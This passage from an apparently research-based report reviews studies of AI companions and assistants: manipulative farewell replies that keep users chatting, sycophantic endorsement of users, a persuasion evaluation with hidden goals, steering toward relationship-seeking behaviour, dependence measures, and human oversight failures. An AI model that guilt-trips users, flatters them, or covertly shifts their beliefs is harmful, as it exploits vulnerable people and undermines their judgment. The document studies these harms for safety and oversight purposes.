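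These experiments show that the mechanism can work, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers used language models to simulate users giving feedback, and designed some of them to reward harmful responses. They acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users plausibly gives such feedback.

Recommenders can also change what people want. For example, a viewer might click on half of a varied selection of videos. She might click on only 30% of angry political videos at first, but on 80% once she has seen twenty of them. Over 100 videos, the varied selection would earn 50 clicks and the angry one 70. Rewarding a system only for the next click favors the varied selection at first, whereas rewarding it for long-term use favors the angry videos from the start. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender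 Systems* (2022) gives the example of a shop whose recommender learns to shift customers' preferences to increase sales, at the customers' expense, without anyone at the shop intending it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to test for manipulation before release. Designers train a model on users' past behaviour, use it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and compare that change with a "safe" one, such as how preferences would change without the recommender. The method worked in simulations. However, a company's past data usually come from people who were already receiving recommendations, so it is hard to estimate how their preferences would have changed otherwise. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, says it is also hard to tell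 whether a recommender is learning a user's preferences or nudging them.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, the user's wishes are clear, and the chatbot has an opportunity to influence the user. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chat logs, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

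The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o wrote most of the user's messages, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so companies can avoid the practice. The researchers could not establish from the audit whether the manipulation came from training or from developers' instructions.

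Three experiments with about 3,300 American adults tested the effects of such replies. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative farewells kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did.

The widely quoted rise of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye. On average, they sent 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell and 3.60 after reading "before you go, I want to say one more thing." They also stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16, so even the most effective tactic held people for only 82 seconds longer. The experiment did not measure whether they came back the next day or had trouble controlling their use.

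Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative farewells. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The companion's plea that it existed only for the user also kept people talking, but guilt did not explain that effect. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, which an engagement metric would have counted as continued use.

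In the second experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In the third, people read a farewell and said how they would react. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to abandon the app. The "one more thing" message did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that watched only cancellations might therefore remove the needy and coercive replies but keep the "one more thing" message, the most effective tactic.

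### What sycophancy does to users

The goodbye experiments measured minutes of extra use, but flattery can also affect decisions outside the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not seem to protect them from sycophancy. In one of the experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but sycophancy influenced their judgment just as much. The notice that Article 50 of the AI Act requires is therefore a poor safeguard against it.

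Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed what users had done with one that disapproved, so it is not entirely clear whether praise made people more stubborn or criticism made them more conciliatory. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral version. The underlying model tended to agree with users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers used a second pass to remove any remaining affirmation from its replies. A company that uses its ordinary chatbot as the neutral comparison may therefore be comparing two models that both flatter users.

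The largest of the five studies assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Participants given an AI were asked to discuss personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. This group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

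These effects are small, and several other measures showed none. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group did not spend significantly less time with other people, feel significantly less understood by them or become significantly less intellectually humble. The researchers also chose topics where flattery could do the most damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But the AI kept no memory between sessions, and a product that remembers its users might have stronger effects. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effects would grow or level off.

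In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could change what people believe and do. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health.

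Each participant gave an initial opinion, such as how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund. Some then talked to a model with a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while in the other it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by staking part of a bonus payment.

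The model outperformed the cards most clearly in finance. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two.

Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model better at changing people's minds. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it did not, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a company cannot tell how much its product influences people just by counting manipulative phrases.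 If it only measures changes of mind, it cannot tell whether good arguments caused them.

The model in the experiment had a hidden goal to persuade, so the 8.8% figure does not estimate how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users. The stakes were also low, and the evaluation did not cover companionship or romance. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a system in the settings where people will use it, so good results on investment advice would not show that an AI companion is safe to release.

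Google DeepMind also sets a threshold in advance. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the critical capability levels in its safety framework, which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). It later called the new level exploratory and described it as a way to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically (Google DeepMind, 2026). Consumer products need a much lower threshold, because an assistant could flatter thousands of lonely customers without coming close to this one.

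### A procedure for release

The hypothetical company could begin by writing scenarios based on how people use its assistant: a job decision, a quarrel, a purchase, a goodbye, and a user who says that friends are no longer worth the trouble. Each scenario should run for many turns, and testers should repeat it because replies vary. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports tests of nine chatbots with simulated users with mental health problems. Risk typically built up over several turns, so checking single replies would have missed much of it. For example, saying "I'm always here for you" once is harmless, but repeating it may do harm if the user is avoiding their family.

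Simulated users make long tests affordable. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates a vulnerable user by giving a language model a fixed belief that it has a real relationship with the chatbot, along with instructions that change as the simulated user's distress rises. At the mild stage, the simulated user might mention ignoring a friend's call to stay in the chat. The company should also include simulated users who show no signs of vulnerability, to check whether the assistant treats the two groups differently.

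A simulated user may not react as a person would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. One simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it did not reproduce people's tendency to push back less when a reply endorses their position. Three other simulators came close to real users, which is a good reason to check each simulator before relying on it.

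Reading a few simulated conversations is not enough for that check. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that each conversation can seem realistic while the whole set differs from what real users do. The errors can also exaggerate harm. In the Google DeepMind evaluation, the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, finds that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in judging assistants. That may hold for how well an assistant completes a task, but a simulated user has no friends to neglect or money to lose, so it cannot show what happens to a person afterwards.

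Real conversation histories avoid part of this problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) took transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots, and tested how other models would respond at points in those conversations. However, the users were replying to a different model from the one being tested, and 18 people cannot represent everyone at risk. A company would also need permission to use such transcripts.

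The company still needs human participants. It can randomly assign adults to the planned assistant or a neutral version, then measure what they believe, what they decide, how they treat other people and how much they like the assistant. An 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction requires about 400 people per group, so a trial with 50 volunteers would probably miss a real harm of that size. The company also can't ethically expose people in crisis to replies it suspects are harmful, so it has to rely on simulations and past transcripts for the users it worries about most.

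The company should write down what counts as failure before it sees any results. It might allow no replies that use guilt or threats to stop someone leaving, and limit how much more often the assistant endorses users' actions than the neutral version does. For the human trial, it should choose the largest harmful effect it would tolerate and release the assistant only if the results rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a trial that is too small can miss a harmful effect.

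Even if 300 test conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could be about 1%. For a service with 5 million conversations a week, that would mean 50,000 failures a week, assuming the tests resemble real use. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. The company would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its memory, since any of these can alter how the assistant responds to a goodbye.

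## Telling attachment and heavy use from dependence

Tests before release can show how an assistant replies to a goodbye, but not how someone lives after six months of using it. After release, the company can easily count hours, messages and return visits. These numbers measure use, and a company that treats them as a measure of dependence will misjudge which users are dependent.

### Two users with the same screen time

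Suppose Farid and Lena each spend 130 minutes a day with the company's assistant. Farid talks to it in one long stretch every evening, mostly about football and the novel he is writing. He is fond of it and would miss it, but when his sister visits he doesn't open it for a week.

Lena opens the AI assistant 26 times a day, for about five minutes each time. After each message from her mother, she asks the assistant to calm her down and then asks what she ought to feel about the message. She has tried to cut down three times. Her manager has warned her about unfinished work.

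The daily total shows only that both are frequent users. Farid also has an attachment, but it does him no visible harm. Lena shows emotional overreliance, because her reliance has become compulsive and she has handed over judgments about her own feelings. Her use is also addictive. The resulting harm is her trouble at work, which does not appear in the company's logs.

A more detailed log would distinguish Farid from Lena, but not Lena from a paralegal who checks 26 citations a day. Time limits are no better at identifying dependence. If China's rules on human-like services covered the assistant, the reminder after two hours of continuous use would appear for Farid every evening but never for Lena.

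These conditions can also occur separately. Someone may rely on a chatbot to get through every bad mood without thinking of it as a friend. A single piece of bad advice can also harm a user who is neither attached to the chatbot nor overreliant on it.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people talk to a chatbot affects their dependence on it. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for 28 days and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

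The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, although they did change what people and the chatbot said. The March 2025 version of the paper had reported effects of the conditions, and some later work still relies on them. For example, *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites the trial as showing that voice and topic influenced dependence, a claim the revised abstract no longer supports.

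The trial's other main result was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also tended to report more emotional dependence and problematic use.

These are correlations, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as a break-up, may have caused both. The first two can happen together. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, which seemed to make them lonelier over time. Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used the chatbot, so the trial can't show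 how they would have felt without one.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports whether the same 981 people preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI at the start and end of the study. Among those assigned to five minutes of personal conversation a day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% in the open-ended group and negligible in the non-personal group.

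Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this pattern is better evidence of cause than the correlation with heavy use. But it only shows a change in what people said they would prefer, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour may not change. A person can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without spending less time with other people, and the trial found no significant effect of topic on that time. Shi and colleagues use the change in stated preference to argue for wider regulation of general-purpose assistants.

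### A month with relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They strengthened or weakened this behaviour with a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations as it generates replies.

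The researchers learned the vector from about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, then applied it to the open model Llama-3.1-70B at five doses, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at +1. Written instructions could have produced similar styles, but a participant could have undone them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The steered model kept its style when simulated users made such requests in the researchers' tests.

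In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and returned a month later. In each trial, the researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm models more helpful. A company that chooses a personality from first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy it a month later.

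Attachment went the other way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, a measure the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models, and it rose over the month with all versions, though faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Participants were earning £12 an hour, so some of that late sadness may have been about the end of paid work. But the pay was the same in every group, so it can't explain the difference between models.

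Attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5. At the full dose of +1, the friendliness put people off. Toning down an overbearing companion might therefore make users more attached to it. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about +0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but this had almost no effect on how much they liked the model and mostly none on attachment or well-being. This weakens the case for rules such as the proposed EU KIDS Act, which would limit a chatbot's memory of minors to prevent dependency. However, adults who talk to a model for ten minutes a day are a poor guide to how a lonely 14-year-old would respond, and memory may matter more after a year.

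Kirk and colleagues see falling appeal combined with rising distress as an early sign of dependence, because people with an addiction can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found this pattern in the individual trajectories of 23% of participants. Another 45.2% both wanted and liked the AI more over time. Not all of the 23% were unwell, since the category is based on the direction of change, not its severity, and includes users of the cold models. The researchers estimate that one more person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about four percentage points. Among people who also discuss personal matters, it is one more for every 11.

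In the trial, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and after a month the models had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. However, they were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was better off. The difference therefore seems to reflect a benefit from discussing policy more than harm from discussing personal matters, although the researchers had not randomised people between the two trials.

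The model's sycophancy also rose with the dose of the vector, from 36.9% to 88.6% on the researchers' measure, across a somewhat wider range of doses than the participants saw. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. A company that wants a friendly assistant would need to know which of the two creates the attachment.

### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

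Trials with assigned conversations miss what people say to a companion they chose themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chats donated by Character.AI and Replika users. The donors came from a survey of 303 companion users reported in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). After removing transcripts that were only role-play, Nguyen's team had 114 conversations from 110 adults.

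Researchers listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm that can arise from a relationship with an AI. Three to five people labelled each conversation turn by turn, and only labels supported by a majority were kept. A user's existing distress didn't count as harm unless something in the conversation linked it to the AI.

Users showed at least one overreliance behaviour in 72 conversations (63.2%), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Only 9.8% of users' messages showed any of these behaviours, and five conversations contained 60.7% of those messages.

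The 63.2% is a share of conversations, not of people who over-rely on a companion, and a single message is enough to put a conversation in that group. The two most common behaviours were treating the AI as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life. Both are ordinary things to do with a companion app, and Nguyen and colleagues don't regard either as harmful in itself. If the hypothetical company applied the percentage to its million weekly users, it would count 632,000 people as at risk, most of them probably like Farid. Signs that would identify someone like Lena were much rarer. In five messages users said they had no need to talk to other people, and one message showed compulsive return.

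The harms varied just as much. One of the 12 conversations was a short exchange in which the chatbot's attempts at humour irritated a new user. In another, a woman who had confided in her chatbot about her family told it that she had nothing left to live for. Counting each as one case of harm hides the difference in severity, which matters most to an overseer.

Overreliance and harm often appeared together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. A person whose marriage is failing may both lean on a chatbot and feel awful, and would perhaps feel worse without it. It also doesn't show that overreliance predicts later harm, because the researchers didn't follow people over time. Among the 63 people whose messages they could date, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

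Some of the overlap also comes from how the categories are defined. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so a user who turns to the AI for comfort can be counted as both emotionally dependent and harmed. Of the 25 times that emotional dependence on the AI coincided with a harm, 11 involved dependency and five involved attachment. A company that copied this scheme would do well to leave those two out of its harm count, because including them partly builds in the link between emotional dependence and harm.

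Three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. Satisfactory meant scoring at least 0.70 on a measure that combines the share of real cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. No set-up reached this score for compulsive return or for having no need to talk to others. The models had almost no examples of either behaviour, and both concern a user's life outside the chat. Each behaviour was also far more common in the tests than in real conversations, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in live use.

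### What the questionnaires measure

An organisation can also ask people directly. Researchers have written many questionnaires for this, but those with "dependence" in the name don't all measure the same thing. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) used the first three in the table. Nguyen and colleagues describe the fourth, LLM-D12. The last comes from *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, for which Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally engaged users in China and then tested their questions on 673 others.

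| Questionnaire | What it covers | Typical content | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Absorption and problematic use | Becoming fully absorbed while using a chatbot | Whether the absorption does any damage |
| AI Dependence Scale | Reliance, and distress without access | Relying too much; feeling uneasy when it is unavailable | How much is too much |
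| Affective Dependence Scale | Emotional need | Needing the chatbot always to be available; being unable to bear losing it | Whether the person has other support |
| LLM-D12 | Dependency for tasks and emotional dependency, scored separately | Relying on it for work; relating to it as a companion | Whether either kind causes harm |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | The strength of an emotional bond | Feeling that the AI's care is real; separation anxiety; emotional investment; romantic intimacy | Whether the bond is good or bad for the person |

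Chen and colleagues designed the last questionnaire to describe the bond as an experience, not as a disorder, so Farid could score high on it without having a problem. A company that used it to screen for dependence would misread the results. It might also miss Lena, who might score low because she feels little for the assistant and only wants it to settle her nerves.

Milton and colleagues compared existing dependence questionnaires with young people's own views of whether they were dependent on chatbots. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. But on average, these 74 disagreed with the statements in the questionnaires, as did the other participants. They scored higher than the others on some items, but not high enough to count as dependent.

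People who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more. The groups did not differ in session length or in how long ago they first tried a chatbot. This is one more reason to doubt timed reminders, which depend on session length.

In their own words, the participants described turning to AI by habit, wanting to save effort, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional work. One felt unable to make a decision before talking to a chatbot, and a programmer had noticed their coding skills fading. Only five of the 74 reported reasons related to companionship. Asking people whether they could bear to lose a chatbot would miss most of this dependence.

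Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires fit young people's experience poorly. They may be right, but someone can also call themselves dependent on a chatbot in the everyday sense that they are dependent on a car. The survey had no third measure, such as an interview with a clinician, to show whether the questionnaires or the self-descriptions were more accurate. Until a study includes one, a company should ask about specific events, such as failed attempts to cut down, and treat any total score with caution.

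### Whether to call it addiction

Some researchers think "addiction" is the right word. *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of online forums that found three types of chatbot addiction, each needing its own recovery strategy. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse among users, along with lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork. If a teenager has deleted and reinstalled an app five times, a milder word could make the problem sound like a mere preference.

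Others object that these symptoms come from research on drugs and gambling. Milton and colleagues cite a warning by Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux that borrowing them risks treating ordinary chatbot use as a disease. For example, Hwang and colleagues define withdrawal as unpleasant feelings when an activity stops or is suddenly reduced, a definition that also covers missing a friend. Distress when a companion service shuts down may therefore be a sign only of attachment.

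The steering-vector trial produced mixed evidence of dependence. Participants came to want the AI more while enjoying it less, which resembles addiction. But larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas the friendliest setting put people off, and a month of use had no measurable effect on most people's health. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely problem for the general population is displacement, in which chatbot use takes time from sleep, exercise or friends. They add that vulnerable users may face worse harms, which ten minutes a day in a supervised study would not reveal.

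The word "addiction" seems justified for a minority who have lost control of their use and are suffering for it. Nobody has a good estimate of how many there are, and it can't be worked out from posts on recovery forums, because people join those when they already believe they have a problem. An organisation can't avoid the term entirely, since ALTAI and China's rules both use it. In its own records, though, "tried to stop three times and missed work" is more useful than "addicted", because a reviewer can check it and a user can dispute it.

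### What users gain

An overseer who looks only for damage will overestimate the case for intervening. Brief conversations with chatbots have immediate benefits, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Some companion users credit the software with making them less lonely or easing suicidal thoughts. One user whose chats Nguyen and colleagues studied told her AI partner that it had helped keep her alive, but she also felt guilty for not spending more time with it. The relationship may have both saved her and put pressure on her, and a label such as "overreliant" records only the pressure.

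It is less clear that the benefits last. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. Texting Sam did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting a fellow student. This is a good reason for universities to introduce students to each other, but it is weaker evidence about people who have no peer to text, such as someone housebound and awake at three in the morning.

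*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a study of 183 people, found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. An average effect near zero could therefore hide different effects on different people.

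The same attachment can also bring both benefit and cost. Fabes and colleagues describe a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues in which people who used chatbots more often were more attached to them. More attached people tended to have higher well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show which came first. Still, a company that tried to eliminate attachment might take away something that helps many of its users.

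### Warning signs and what else they could mean

Every sign in the table has an innocent explanation at least as common as the worrying one. The evidence in the last column rarely appears in a single conversation. The company has to gather much of it from months of use or by asking the user, and may never learn about some of it, such as a warning from the person's employer.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Further evidence needed |
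|---|---|---|
| Sessions of several hours | A hobby, a long project, or an illness that keeps the person at home | Whether the person can stop when they want to, and what they give up to continue |
| Many short visits a day, and more each month | A new job or course in which the assistant is useful | Failed attempts to cut down; whether the person can manage when it is unavailable |
| Calling the AI a friend or saying "I love you" | Role-play, affection or a figure of speech | Whether the person also withdraws from people or gives up their own judgment |
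| Sadness or guilt at leaving | Ordinary attachment or politeness, or a reply that provoked the guilt | How long it lasts, whether it disturbs sleep or work, and what the AI said just before |
| Asking the AI what to feel or decide | Wanting a second opinion on a hard choice | Whether the person ever rejects its advice, and whether small decisions now need it too |
| Saying there is no need to talk to anyone else | A joke, a bad day, or a subject too private for friends | Contact with other people over the following weeks, from the person's own account |
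| Coming back minutes after a goodbye | A forgotten question, or a message designed to draw the person back | Whether it happens repeatedly and against the person's stated wish to stop |
| A high score on a dependence questionnaire | Heavy but useful reliance at work, or strong feelings that do no harm | Specific examples of lost control and of harm that followed |

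## Deciding who oversees and what they may stop

Lena's failed attempts to cut down will lead to help only if someone at the company learns of them, understands what they mean and has the authority to act. These could easily be three different people: a support agent who reads her message, an analyst who notices that visits are getting shorter and more frequent, and a product manager who controls how the assistant behaves. Unless the company has decided who is responsible for what, each can reasonably assume that someone else will handle the problem.

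### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight, which differ in what the overseers look at and what they can change. Real-time overseers watch single cases and can halt, alter or override an output before it does harm. Systemic overseers study aggregate data over days or weeks, and can retrain or redesign the system or change how people work with it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-written report, a developer notices that the software is getting worse across many scans, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

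At the hypothetical company, the real-time layer could be reviewers working in shifts. They would see conversations that a user reports or that a classifier (an automated test that labels messages) marks as urgent. If one conversation in a thousand reached them, they would have 5,000 a week, which about ten full-time people could read at five minutes per conversation. A reviewer could stop the assistant's replies in one conversation or start the crisis protocol, but could not change the model for everyone. Because the assistant answers within seconds, a reviewer will rarely prevent the first harmful reply but may prevent later ones.

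The systemic layer could be an analyst, a psychologist and an engineer who meet weekly to review trends, random samples and test results. They can find harms that look trivial in any one chat. In the goodbye experiment, the most effective farewell kept people for another 82 seconds, which across 500,000 conversations a week would take up about 11,400 hours of people's time.

A compliance officer would check complaints, logs and test results against the law before each release and monthly between releases. She would also need to enforce the company's written limits, because a product could comply with the law and still leave people like Lena dependent on it.

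The layers also have to pass cases to each other. A reviewer who sees the same guilt-inducing reply three times in one night can stop three conversations, but only the systemic team can remove the cause. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a risk that it would become unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible for what. The company should therefore name one person for each decision, with a deputy, and set a deadline for answering anything a reviewer passes on.

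### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs more than a formal appointment to be effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and how much of each a person needs depends on the setting. It still helps explain why an arrangement fails, because each condition fails in a different way.

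An overseer lacks the means to intervene if the stop button is broken or if other people ignore the overseer's decisions. At the example company, a reviewer's escalations might all go to an inbox that nobody opens. The company can check for this by picking twenty old escalations and finding out what changed as a result.

Access to information means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. A systemic team that receives only session lengths and satisfaction scores can't distinguish Farid's case from Lena's, however much authority it has. Overseers also need time, since a person with a few seconds for each warning may see all the relevant facts without taking them in.

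Sterz and colleagues call the third condition self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which requires staying alert. Their example of a job that undermines it is overseeing self-driving vehicles when the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The EDPS restates the condition as agency and stresses that operators must be able to override a system without fearing the consequences. A company needs to satisfy both versions. A reviewer in the ninth hour of a night shift is not alert enough, and one who saw a colleague lose a bonus for pausing a popular feature may be afraid to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends designing overseers' jobs to support self-control by giving them stimulating tasks and autonomy.

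An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must keep hiring software fair but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Paperwork can have a similar effect, because someone who must write a report after every override, and doubts that they could justify it, may let a bad output stand.

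According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. It would therefore be unfair to blame a reviewer for a harm they had no means of stopping. Taking away real choice may also change how overseers see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

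### Reviewers in Poland and Australia

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups and determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes this mostly to lack of time, and partly to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

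In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Good scores could also explain a low override rate, but the clerks were accepting results from a system that many of their own offices didn't value. The government decided to abolish it after criticism from campaigners and auditors and a ruling by the Constitutional Court, not because the clerks had corrected it.

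Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used averaged income data to demand money back from welfare recipients. The EDPS treats it as a failure of intentions, in which employees approved debt notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. A passage from the Royal Commission's findings, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, suggests an earlier failure in the scheme's design. The designers expected most cases to run entirely online and wanted to minimize human involvement on the department's side, preferably to nothing, so better targets would not have helped in cases that had no reviewer.

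Robodebt's problems extended to the people above the reviewers. A former general manager testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because government budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). An official report found that intimidating leaders had made employees feel unable to raise risks (InDaily, *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules*, 2024). Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), found that one official had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the original proposal for a cabinet committee. Officials who might have objected at that stage therefore had false information.

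### The experiment with hiring and lending professionals

Poland's clerks almost never overrode the system. But an experiment at the European Commission's research centre shows that frequent overrides don't prove oversight is good. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated.

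The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each applicant did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" kind used neither attribute.

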